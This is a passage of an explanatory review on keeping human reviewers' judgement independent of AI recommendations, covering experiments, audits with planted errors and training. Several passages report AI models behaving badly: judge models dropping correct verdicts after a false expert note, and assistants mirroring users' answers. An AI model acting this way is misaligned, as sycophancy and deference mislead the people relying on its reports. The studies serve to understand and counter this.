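The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry that reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not fit the law, but officials went ahead. Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies themselves, but under the scheme the people who received the letters had to disprove the debt. According to the Federal Court, the government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from around 433,000 people.

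Some humans did review these debts properly. From 2017, members of an independent tribunal ruled in individual cases that income averaging could not prove a debt. An appeal might have produced a binding precedent, but the department did not appeal and kept averaging other people's incomes. The reviewers had the competence, time and authority to decide individual cases, but no power to stop the department from using averaging.

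Robodebt used simple arithmetic, so it provides little evidence about how officials respond to advice from modern AI. But it supports Green's view that an institution should have to justify a system before using it, because a public examination of the averaging rule could have exposed the problem in 2015.

### The case for keeping oversight rules

Defenders of oversight rules accept much of the evidence about human weakness but draw a different conclusion from it. In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Johann Laux (2023) argues that institutions should expect overseers to fail and plan for it, as democracies do with people in power. His proposals include limited terms for overseers, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. He also distinguishes overseers whose approval is part of the decision from those who correct it afterwards, because the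 two groups need different kinds of help.

The AI Act also relies on more than the reviewer. Article 14 describes oversight as a way to reduce risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements, such as risk management and accuracy. A legal right to override the machine has some value even if reviewers seldom use it well. Without that right, a credit officer who noticed that the software had misread a salary could do nothing about the error.

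These replies weaken Green's argument that the rules legitimise bad systems, but only where an organisation meets the other requirements and gives its reviewers workable conditions. They do not answer his demand for evidence, and he does not oppose human oversight that has been shown to work. His public approval stage suits a government agency better than a private bank, but the bank could still meet his demand for evidence by testing its officers on applications where it knows the right answer, one of the procedures discussed in the next section.

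## Which working procedures keep reviewers deciding for themselves?

Reviewers are most likely to decide for themselves if they record an answer before seeing the machine's, have time to read the original evidence, and work for an organisation that tests how many mistakes they catch. These measures all take time, and none works completely. Experiments give less support to quicker measures, such as a reminder to check, a statement that the reviewer is responsible, or a colleague at the same screen.

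### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A recruiter who sees a red label before she opens a CV may look for reasons to reject the candidate. If she records her own decision before she sees the label, it cannot shape how she reads the CV. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people think before they accept advice. It also preserves her first judgement, which ordinary approval logs do not record.

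*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports the best-known test, which predates today's chatbots. In it, 199 online participants saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it.

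On the questions the AI got wrong, people without AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the AI's suggestion immediately and 27% for those with one of the forcing designs. Forcing therefore recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the AI's mistakes. It reduced the share who followed the wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment provides no evidence that deciding first works better than simply waiting.

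Across all the questions, forcing made almost no difference to accuracy (57% against 56%), probably because people rejected more of the AI's good suggestions along with the bad ones.

The less people liked or trusted a design, the better they did when the AI was wrong, though average ratings for the forcing designs were only slightly lower than for the others. A company that let its staff choose the design they liked best could easily end up with the least protective one. Forcing helped people spot the ingredient whether or not they enjoyed effortful thinking, but only those who enjoyed it got significantly better at choosing the best replacement.

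A newer trial, the GPT-4 study described earlier, was less favourable to deciding first. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned clinicians either to see GPT-4's analysis before giving their own or to answer first. Those who answered first scored 82% after seeing the analysis, compared with 85% for those who saw it at the start, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, those who saw it at the start scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

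The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's advice, and the AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors who used it. The trial therefore shows the possible drawbacks of deciding first when the AI is good, but provides little evidence of how well deciding first protects people when the AI is wrong. The doctors who answered first spent about a minute longer on each case, or a minute and a half once the researchers excluded those who had not followed the instructions. Six of the 43 had not, so employers whose software lets staff skip the step may find that some do.

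These doctors recorded a first answer before seeing the AI's analysis, so the researchers could compare their answers before and after. The doctors improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12.

In the trial, doctors pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the AI's supposedly independent analysis drifted towards them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI listed all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it had not, despite instructions to disregard the doctor's input. A recruiter should therefore record her decision somewhere the tool cannot read, or its agreement will be very weak evidence that she is right.

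Other kinds of forcing ask the reviewer a question instead of hiding the AI's answer. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group first had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

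People asked to look for assumptions accepted flawed drafts less often than people asked a "what if" question about a changed step, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. Answering both kinds of question did not help further. Participants nevertheless rated the "what if" question as more helpful.

Even the advantage of looking for assumptions is uncertain. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the group that looked for assumptions was the least accurate. The adjusted analysis also reversed the order of task difficulty, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. Until someone resolves this, organisations have little reason to expect much from an on-screen question.

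### Holding reviewers accountable

Accountability should make people check more, because they may have to defend their decisions, but its effect depends on what they are accountable for and whether they take it seriously. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Holding some of them accountable made no significant difference to their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, whether or not the researchers had made them accountable. The researchers noticed this only when they looked back through the data, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable.

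In a later experiment, reported in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), students did make fewer errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a smaller experiment in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless the researchers had made them accountable.

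A sentence in the instructions is a much weaker measure. In the hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, people checked the AI's recommendations more when they read that the system could make errors, but not when they read that they were responsible for the selection. Those who checked more tended to choose more suitable applicants. The warning may have worked better because it gave people something to look for.

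Accountability can also make decisions worse. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, by Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, cites earlier research in which people who had to answer to someone chose what they expected that person to prefer. If a recruiter's manager championed the AI tool, agreeing with the tool is the recruiter's safest choice, and greater accountability will push her further towards it. Employers can also undo the benefit of accountability by applying it to speed, for example by making a recruiter explain why she cleared only 60 files today but never why she approved a particular one.

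An employer could pick a few of a reviewer's decisions each week, including approvals, and ask her to explain them to someone who has read the file. This takes two people about an hour. Its value depends on the second person caring more about whether the decision was right than whether it matched the tool's recommendation.

### Adding a second person

Many organisations would expect two reviewers to catch more errors than one. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. They used the same flight simulator as in her first study, with an aid that failed in the same ways. Both members of a pair had to monitor the instruments. Only the "pilot" steered and pressed the buttons, and the "co-pilot" also worked through multiplication problems.

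Pairs did no better than students working alone. Across the experiment, students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directives. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" beside every directive, but this made no difference either. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same result in the published version of the study.

Skitka also varied what the students learned beforehand, and this was the only measure that had an effect.

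| Instructions before the flights | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the instruments | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| They must check it, with an explanation of omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

The explanation reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the usual instructions, but had no effect on omission errors. A directive from the aid can remind a student of the explanation, but when the aid misses an event, nothing happens on the screen to remind them.

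The study tested two people sharing one monitoring task, which is how many organisations use a second approver. It did not test two people judging the same case separately. If two recruiters each independently catch 35% of a tool's mistakes, together they would catch 58% (1 − 0.65²). The real figure would be lower, because a mistake that is hard for one recruiter to see is usually hard for the other.

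A separate second reading doubles the work of review, so it makes most sense for high-stakes decisions or for cases where the first reviewer and the AI disagree. It also has to stay separate, because a second recruiter who can see both the tool's score and her colleague's approval has two recommendations to follow and even less reason to open the file.

### Checking somewhere else, or with another model

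Reviewers can check an AI's answer by opening the source document, calling a referee or looking up a qualification in a public register. If they instead ask the chatbot whether it is sure, they may get a better argument for the same wrong answer, as the consultants at BCG did. A check helps only if the second source does not depend on the first. The officers of the Royal Majesty plotted their position on paper every hour, but they copied it from the GPS, so the plot could not reveal a GPS error. A recruiter makes the same mistake if she checks the AI's ranking against an interview summary that the same AI wrote.

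Checking sources by hand is slow, and a second AI model can do some of it in seconds. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* provides the best evidence that this helps people. In that trial, physicians did better with a traffic light based on three other models, but the researchers did not test the traffic light on its own.

A critic can fail because it has the same blind spots as the model it checks. If a hiring tool favours CVs that its own model wrote, as in the simulation described in the opening section, a second copy of that model will probably approve its choices. Using a model from another developer reduces this risk, although the two developers may have trained their models on much of the same text.

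Critics also defer to verdicts they have already read. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, asked four models to judge whether AI agents had completed their tasks, and gave them tools to inspect the results. They then added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Depending on the model and the task, the note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it.

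The models had often checked the work. In one example, a model confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied correctly, then failed the work because the note said requirements were unmet. In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude models in the study, the model reached the correct conclusion and then abandoned it. These two models also reversed more often when they investigated for longer. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted having "only skimmed" the work changed about one in ten correct verdicts. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect but did not remove it.

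The harm a false claim does also depends on whether it reassures or raises an alarm. *Trusting the Tool* tested models that looked for security flaws in computer code using notes from another program. False notes that a safety check was present reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 points. False notes that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. Brown and colleagues found the opposite on four of their five sets of tasks: false claims of failure did more damage than false claims of success. Their note gave only a general verdict, whereas each false alarm about the code named something specific that the model could look up.

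Checking each note against the code in a separate request, then showing the auditing model which notes had turned out to be false, raised accuracy by 12 points for one model when the notes were falsely reassuring. For a second model, the gain was about half as large and could have been due to chance. Telling the models to be sceptical of the notes did not reliably help.

A critic can also fail by rejecting correct work. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models reviewed restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The evidence of each mistake was always visible, and the models caught at least 99% of the mistakes. But some models also rejected correct recommendations, especially when these came with a detailed account of how carefully the work had been checked. In the worst case, the share of correct recommendations that a model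 rejected rose from 58% to 96% as the account grew longer. Two Claude models hardly changed. A company that tested its critic only on flawed work would miss this problem, because all five models did almost perfectly on that part of the test.

These results suggest giving the critic the original evidence and one specific claim at a time, and withholding the first model's verdict, its description of how carefully it worked and any comments from staff. If a tool writes that a candidate "has no management experience", the critic should receive the CV and that sentence, without the score. A person then has to look at the line the critic cites, because otherwise she is deferring to the critic instead of the first model.

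### Evidence on the screen and time to read it

Reviewers check a recommendation more readily when the evidence is beside it. Kupfer and colleagues recommend showing recruiters less aggregated data, such as an applicant's results on each requirement, instead of a single overall rating. Their evidence for this is limited, because people who had the highly aggregated version spent less time on the screen that displayed it, but this does not show that they chose worse applicants.

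Linking each statement to its source passage may matter as much as showing more data. When Chen and colleagues labelled each piece of evidence with the restaurant it described, the models rejected far fewer correct recommendations. The study did not test people, but a recruiter faces the same difficulty if she reads about "a gap in employment" in a summary and has to search four pages to find it.

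Giving reviewers more evidence does not help if they have no time to read it. An organisation can give each reviewer fewer cases, but this helps less than it appears to unless it also hires more reviewers.

Suppose a recruiter has 400 minutes a day to review 200 files, and the tool is wrong on ten of them (5%). If she spends two minutes on each file and catches 20% of the mistakes, she catches two a day. If she spends eight minutes on each of 50 files chosen at random and catches 70% of the mistakes in them, she catches fewer than two on average, and nobody reviews the other 150. Spending longer on fewer files works better when she reviews the 50 where the tool is most likely to be wrong. If those files contain five of the ten mistakes, she catches 3.5 on average. The other 150 then become automated decisions, so the legal safeguards for such decisions apply to them.

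Many systems require a reason only when the reviewer disagrees with the AI. This makes agreeing quicker and implies that only disagreement needs defending. Requiring a short reason for either decision removes that difference. The case for this rule rests mainly on this argument about effort, and the rule can easily fail, because a recruiter in a hurry will paste in the AI's own summary. Asking recruiters to name one fact from the CV that the summary omits makes this harder. It adds perhaps half a minute per file, or more than an hour and a half across 200 files, so it suits smaller workloads.

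### What a 98% approval rate can mean

An organisation that has adopted these measures still needs to know whether they work. It cannot tell from the approval rate, which is the number most likely to be available. In the invented example below, three recruiters each review 1,000 recommendations and approve 980 of them.

| | Recruiter A | Recruiter B | Recruiter C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations from the tool | 20 | 100 | 10 |
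| Wrong recommendations she rejects | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Right recommendations she rejects | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Mistakes after her review | 0 | 90 | 30 |

Recruiter A is excellent. Recruiter B misses most of a poor tool's mistakes, and Recruiter C triples the mistakes of a good tool. A target for the override rate would not help, because each of them could meet it by rejecting a few more files at random.

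An employer can test whether reviewers catch wrong recommendations by planting some, as researchers did in Skitka's simulations and the trials with physicians. It can take old applications for which a panel has agreed on the right answer, attach a wrong recommendation to each, and mix them into the queue. Someone has to remove them before they affect a real applicant.

The planted errors should be rare and similar to the ones the tool really makes. If recruiters find an absurd mistake in every tenth file, they will look harder than usual, and the audit will overstate how well they normally catch errors. They should know that audits take place, but not which files are included. The employer should also include cases where the tool is right and count how many of those the recruiters reject. Otherwise, a recruiter who rejects everything will score well.

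### Working through an audit

Suppose a company plants 40 wrong recommendations among 2,000 real ones in a month, and its recruiters catch 14 of them. The catch rate is 14 ÷ 40, or 35%. Forty is a small sample, so the company needs a range as well. The Wilson method, a standard way of calculating one for a proportion, gives a 95% confidence interval of:

(0.35 + 1.96²/80 ± 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65/40 + 1.96²/6,400)) ÷ (1 + 1.96²/40) = 0.363 ± 0.142

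The true catch rate is therefore probably between 22% and 50%. Even at 50%, half of the mistakes get through.

The company can now estimate how many real mistakes it is missing. Suppose the recruiters also rejected 40 of the 2,000 real recommendations, and a panel reread those files and judged that 28 of the 40 were wrong. If the recruiters catch real mistakes as often as planted ones, the tool made about 80 mistakes (28 ÷ 0.35), and the recruiters missed about 52 of them. Using the two ends of the interval for the 35% catch rate gives a range of 28 to 99 missed mistakes.

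Suppose also that each wrong decision costs £100 and each check costs £1, as in the earlier example. The review saved £2,800 by correcting 28 mistakes, lost £1,200 by rejecting 12 good recommendations, and cost £2,000 in staff time, so the company would have been £400 better off without it. A slower review at £1.50 a file that caught 70% of the mistakes would leave the company £1,400 better off than having no review, if it rejected no more good recommendations than before. On these figures, the company should either improve the review or stop paying for it.

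The company should start with the 26 planted errors that its recruiters didn't catch. If recruiters never opened those files, the likely causes are workload and habit, and it might help to give them fewer cases or have them decide before seeing the tool's recommendation. If they opened the files and still agreed with the tool, the company should look at how the tool presents its reasons and whether the recruiters know enough to judge them. If most of the 26 are of one kind, such as misread career breaks, the company should recheck recent approvals of that kind, since the same mistake has probably harmed real applicants.

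The recruiters should get prompt feedback on the planted errors they missed, because payment and quick feedback together helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject wrong answers. But the audit is too small to rank individual recruiters. If a recruiter received eight planted errors and caught three, their true catch rate could be anywhere from 14% to 69%.

After changing the procedure, the company should repeat the audit with new errors. If the recruiters catch 22 of 40 next time, the rate will have risen from 35% to 55%, but the improvement could be due to chance, because its confidence interval runs from about −1 to 41 points. Planting 160 errors in each audit, or combining several months of audits, would halve the width of that interval.

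### One hiring process from start to finish

The company with 10,000 applications for 100 places could combine these measures as follows. The numbers are illustrative, and each company would have to set its own.

1. The company chooses which decisions stay human. Recruiters and hiring managers decide what the job requires, how to treat career breaks and who gets an offer. Software applies the right-to-work rule, and the AI tool scores the remaining applications against the written criteria. One named person is responsible for each of these choices.

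2. Before launch, recruiters judge 300 past applications without the tool, and the tool scores the same ones. A panel that has seen neither set of results agrees the right answers. If the tool does better on school-leavers and the recruiters do better on career-changers, the company divides the work that way.

3. The company decides which files people will read. Recruiters take the 1,500 applications nearest the tool's cut-off and another 500 chosen at random from the rest, so that they also see confident rejections. At six minutes each, this takes 200 hours. Where the law allows, the company declares the other 8,000 decisions automated and tells those applicants how to get a human review.

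4. For each of the 2,000 files, a recruiter reads the CV and records a decision and the main fact behind it where the tool cannot read them. She then sees the tool's score, with a link from each claim to the relevant line of the CV. She can change her mind, and gives a reason whether she agrees with the tool or not.

5. When she and the tool still disagree, a second recruiter receives the CV without the score or the first decision. A model from another developer checks disputed facts one at a time, also without seeing the score.

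6. The company plants errors throughout the hiring season, along with cases the tool got right. It uses the 500 random files to estimate the tool's own error rate, and compares results across groups of applicants.

7. Before launch, the company also writes down when it will withdraw the tool. It might do so if the tool is wrong in more than 5% of the random files, if it rejects good applicants from one group noticeably more often, or if the supplier changes the model and nobody has repeated the test in step 2. A low catch rate is first a reason to repair the review. If the tool's error rate is also high, the company stops using the tool while it does so.

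8. The head of recruitment can switch the tool off without asking the supplier or the board. Reading all 10,000 applications by hand would take 1,000 hours, or four weeks for ten recruiters who each spend 25 hours a week on it. The company therefore keeps ten people who can do the work and leaves four spare weeks in the hiring calendar. Without them, it would probably keep using a tool that had failed its own tests.

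## Can people be trained to keep their own judgement?

Training can make people check a machine's output more and resist some of its persuasion, but no course has made them reliable reviewers. The gains tend to be limited to the kind of failure people practised on, and the trials of AI training described here followed people for two days at most. Practising without AI is a remedy for lost skill, but nobody has worked out how much practice an office worker needs.

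Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, which set out the attentional model described earlier, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that experts have it as well as beginners. Later evidence supports the conclusion about experts, since wrong suggestions misled even the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment that Sánchez describes. But training did have some effect on Skitka's students, who followed about a third fewer wrong directives after learning about omission and commission errors. The review's conclusion about training is therefore better supported if it means that no training removes the bias than if it means that training has no effect.

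### Meeting the machine's failures

The most promising exception comes from Manzey's own laboratory, where students experienced an automated aid's failures during training instead of only hearing about them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, recruited 24 engineering students to run the simulated life-support system described earlier. The students first learned to find faults by hand in a four-hour session. On another day they learned to use an aid that raised an alarm and named the fault, and the researchers warned all of them that it could fail.

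For half of the students, the aid then handled all ten practice faults correctly. For the other half, it stayed silent on two of the ten, and feedback from the experimenter made clear that it had failed. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid missed the 10th and 13th of 14 faults and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Students who were only warned | Students who also met missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
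| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Students who encountered missed alarms in training watched the system more closely than the others, and far fewer of them overlooked the first fault that the aid missed. The other students had caught up by the second such fault, so they learned about as much from a single failure during the test as they would have from the training. An employer would still prefer the training if that first failure is expensive.

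The training made no difference to whether students followed wrong diagnoses. Most of those who followed the last wrong diagnosis had skipped some of the readings they needed to test it. In an earlier experiment, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, however, students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely when the aid reported nothing. People seem to lose trust only in the function that failed.

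A recruiter who has seen her tool miss impossible dates on a CV may therefore start looking for other things it misses, but still accept its assessment of "limited evidence of leadership". Her training would have to include both omissions and wrong assessments. The experiment had only about a dozen students in each group and tested them on the same day as the training, so the size of the benefit is uncertain and its duration is unknown.

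### Lessons on how AI works and fails

A language model can go wrong in more ways than a trainer could demonstrate, so courses in AI literacy mostly teach general principles. EU law now gives employers a reason to offer such courses, but there is little evidence that the courses protect people's judgement. The trial with physicians in Pakistan provides none, because all the physicians had taken such a course and there was no untrained group to compare them with.

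In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave 76 French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models produce text, why fluent answers can be wrong, and how to judge a prompt and its answer. Two days later, these pupils and 40 others who had not taken the workshop solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

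| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

The pupils who attended the workshop also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and scored modestly higher on the problems. The difference in follow-up questions is the most impressive result, because the pupils had not practised the science tasks in the workshop.

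It is less clear whether these pupils had become better at telling good prompts from bad ones. They accepted fewer prompts overall, and the researchers could not rule out that the drop was equally large for both kinds. The school also assigned whole classes to the two groups by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start.

Training people can also change the advice AI gives them. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 people to rank items by usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. People who ranked the items poorly got worse advice, because the assistant tended to mirror what they had told it. Training people to write prompts that discourage sycophancy reduced the mirroring and improved the advice, but their mistakes still affected it. A recruiter with this training would get somewhat more independent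 advice but would still need to judge it.

A trial that counts only how many of a tool's wrong answers people reject cannot show whether a training course improves their decisions. Suppose a recruitment tool is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a course raises the share of wrong answers that recruiters correct from 20% to 50%. That removes three mistakes. But if the course also raises the share of right answers they overturn from 2% to 6%, it adds between three and four. The company would have paid for a course that made its recruiters more sceptical but slightly increased their mistakes overall.

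### Warnings about persuasion

A short warning can protect people from a chatbot that is trying to persuade them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed a political question with an AI instructed to change their minds. Beforehand, some read a paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and can be prompted to persuade or manipulate.

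The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%), though the absolute reduction was small, about two points on a 100-point scale. Adding which side the AI would argue for made no significant difference to the warning's effect, so an employer might not need to know a tool's particular bias before warning staff about it.

Orchinik and Rand warned people before the conversation and measured their views immediately after it. A recruiter who hears the same warning at an induction course may have forgotten it by the time she argues with an AI tool about a ranking. The experiments also could not show whether the warning made people reject good arguments as well as bad ones, because the questions were contested political ones with reasonable arguments on both sides.

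*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer lesson, which had a similar effect. Participants played the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word, imitated example answers, and chose which of two acceptable replies would earn the higher reward. In these exercises they produced persuasive messages and saw how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details. A control group watched a video about the history of AI.

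Each of the 274 participants then talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one tried to get money for no particular cause, and one recommended hotels, some of which it labelled "featured". The lesson cut the odds of being persuaded by 42%. For example, if 50% of untrained people were persuaded, about 37% of trained people would be. The result only just reached statistical significance.

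The odds cover all three chatbots, so turning down a charity counts as a success. There are some signs that the lesson did more than make people refuse. Among those who paid, trained participants gave more on average than untrained ones to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). But these averages exclude everyone who refused, and the lesson may have changed who refused.

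Trust in AI is again a poor guide to whether training has worked. Orchinik and Rand found that their warning reduced persuasion without significantly lowering people's general trust in AI. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which a lesson about AI as a source lowered trust but did not reduce the influence of AI misinformation on people's reasoning. A company that evaluates courses with a questionnaire about trust could therefore drop one that works or keep one that does not.

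### Learning to recognise persuasive tactics

Walsh reports that the researchers who studied GPT-4's arguments with consultants want companies to teach staff to recognise its tactics. The researchers did not test such training, but it resembles psychological inoculation, in which people meet a weakened form of manipulation first so that they can resist the real thing. In the online game *Bad News*, for instance, players play someone who spreads misinformation, and afterwards they rate tweets that use common misinformation techniques as less reliable.

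Inoculation has a good record against misinformation in posts and articles. A meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026), found that it helped people tell reliable content from unreliable content without making them distrust everything. In five further studies with 7,286 people, inoculation against emotional manipulation helped people identify it, but they got better at telling true from false only when they were also prompted to think about accuracy.

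Most of this research used fixed messages, and *AI Watchdog* notes that the benefit may not carry over to conversations in which helpful and manipulative replies alternate. The role-playing lesson by Fan and colleagues comes closest to testing this, since participants practised some persuasive tactics before encountering a persuasive chatbot. But the lesson also taught many other things, so practising the tactics may not have contributed to the result.

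Another reason the training may not transfer is that AI systems seem to persuade mainly by making many factual claims, and a recruiter can know that a long list of claims can be persuasive without knowing which of them are false. Training in tactics is most likely to help if it teaches her what to do when she notices one, such as leaving the chat and opening the CV.

The timing of reminders also matters. *AI Watchdog* cites brain-imaging research in which people disregarded warnings that interrupted a task but paid much more attention to the same warnings at quieter moments. In a hiring system, a reminder would work better between two files than halfway through one.

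### Practising without the machine

A recruiter may know that her tool makes mistakes but no longer be able to spot them. Courses about AI do not help with this, so some professions rely on regular practice. In the United States, an airline pilot may fly an aircraft type in service only if they have made three take-offs and landings in it, or in an approved simulator, in the previous 90 days. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration also urged airlines to encourage manual flying when conditions are suitable.

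These rules may protect the wrong skills. In a 2014 experiment by Casner and others, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Making three landings every 90 days gives pilots little practice at these skills. If office work is similar, a recruiter who has used a scoring tool for a year will still read a CV competently but may struggle to compare two candidates without a score.

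How often people need to practise depends on the skill. Hospital staff start to lose their resuscitation skills within months of a course, so some hospitals have switched from a class every two years to a few minutes of practice every three months. Nobody has established how often people need to practise the judgements they now make with AI.

Working without AI may not be enough for people to preserve their judgement if nobody tells them how they did. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI after the tool arrived, yet their unaided detection rate fell. If the tool caused the fall, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. These were routine examinations, and a doctor who misses a growth in one does not usually find out that day.

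A company could instead give each of its ten recruiters 20 old applications every quarter, all with right answers already agreed by a panel. The recruiters would judge them without the tool and see their results immediately. At six minutes an application, this would take the team 80 hours a year. Twenty applications are too few to reveal much about any one recruiter, but the team's combined 200 would be enough to show a large change. For example, a fall from 80% correct to 70% would probably be more than chance, provided the two sets of applications were equally difficult.

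### How juniors gain experience

Practice of this kind maintains a skill that someone already has. New recruiters used to learn it by reading hundreds of ordinary applications, but companies now give that work to AI first. Managers may then ask a new recruiter to review the AI's output, although she has never done the work herself.

Studies of beginners suggest that what people learn when working with AI depends on which part of the work it takes over. A Stanford University review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) describes Canadian undergraduates, new to programming, who had AI write complete solutions. They did well on the task but showed little understanding of the code. However, the small study of past colonoscopy records mentioned earlier found that doctors who trained with AI did better later. A trainee using that tool still has to steer the camera and decide what to remove, while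 a student who pastes a programming exercise into an AI tool may have nothing left to do.

The company in the previous section compared its tool with its recruiters on 300 past applications, which would also make good training material. A new recruiter could judge each one, then see the tool's answer and the panel's. Reading all of them would take her about 30 hours. She would see the tool's real mistakes, including problems it missed and good candidates it marked down. No trial has tested this for recruiters, but it combines the failure training that helped Bahner's students with practice at the task.

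The obstacle is cost, because a junior who screens old applications produces nothing the company needs that week and may leave for a competitor once she is trained. Each company is therefore tempted to leave the training to others. Medicine deals with this by requiring trainees to gain supervised experience before they can practise alone, whatever their hospital would prefer. Recruitment has no such requirement, so a company that expects to need experienced reviewers in ten years must pay to train them or hope that another company does.

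### Schools and universities

Schools face the same problem earlier, because their pupils are still learning to read closely and reason for themselves. Education Week reported that in September 2026 New York City banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. These are the two largest school districts in the United States.

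The evidence that could guide such policies is limited. Walker and colleagues drew on a collection of 1,686 papers about AI in education, of which 52 met the reviewers' standard for strong causal evidence. Education Week reported that only 52 could test cause and effect, which is slightly too harsh. Of the 868 papers added in the latest update, 201 were randomised trials or comparisons designed to work like them, and 32 of these met the standard.

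Students were more likely to learn when they used AI to understand new material than when they had it produce the work, though neither use helped consistently. US college students who mainly used AI to draft essays wrote better ones with it, but their advantage disappeared on a later essay written without it. Some studies found that students who used AI to learn unfamiliar material did better on tests taken without it, and in some cases the gains lasted three days to a week. The review found no good evidence about longer periods.

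One study in the review shows that good results during practice can be misleading. Bastani and others (2025) worked with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher went over the topic, students practised with the help randomly assigned to their class, and then they sat an exam without AI, books or notes. Some classes practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4. Others used a tutor version, which had the correct solutions and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. A control group had only its books and notes.

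| | Practice score compared with the control group | Exam score compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Students with the ordinary chatbot did much better while they had it but worse after losing access, and they did not realise they had learned less. The tutor version avoided this harm, but its very large improvement in practice scores did not carry over to the exam. A school that judged either tool by students' homework would have reached the wrong conclusion, as would an employer who judged a junior by documents she wrote with AI.

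A tool designed for teaching can also do harm in an ordinary course. *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) discusses a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates at a US public university. Access to an AI tutor built into the course lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other sections of the same course, and cut activity on the course's online learning system by 0.90 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that the tutor may have displaced other ways of studying. In his title, Bartanen signals doubts about how to read the result.

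Some readers of the research have become more hopeful. In January 2026 the economist David Deming could find only a few good studies, and they showed that AI without guardrails harmed learning. By November he had read more than 75, mostly randomised trials, and they gave him "some cause for optimism" (Deming 2026, *The education of an AI skeptic*). Uniformly positive summaries of the research deserve less confidence. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay 2026) describes an audit of such summaries that found serious flaws peer review had missed.

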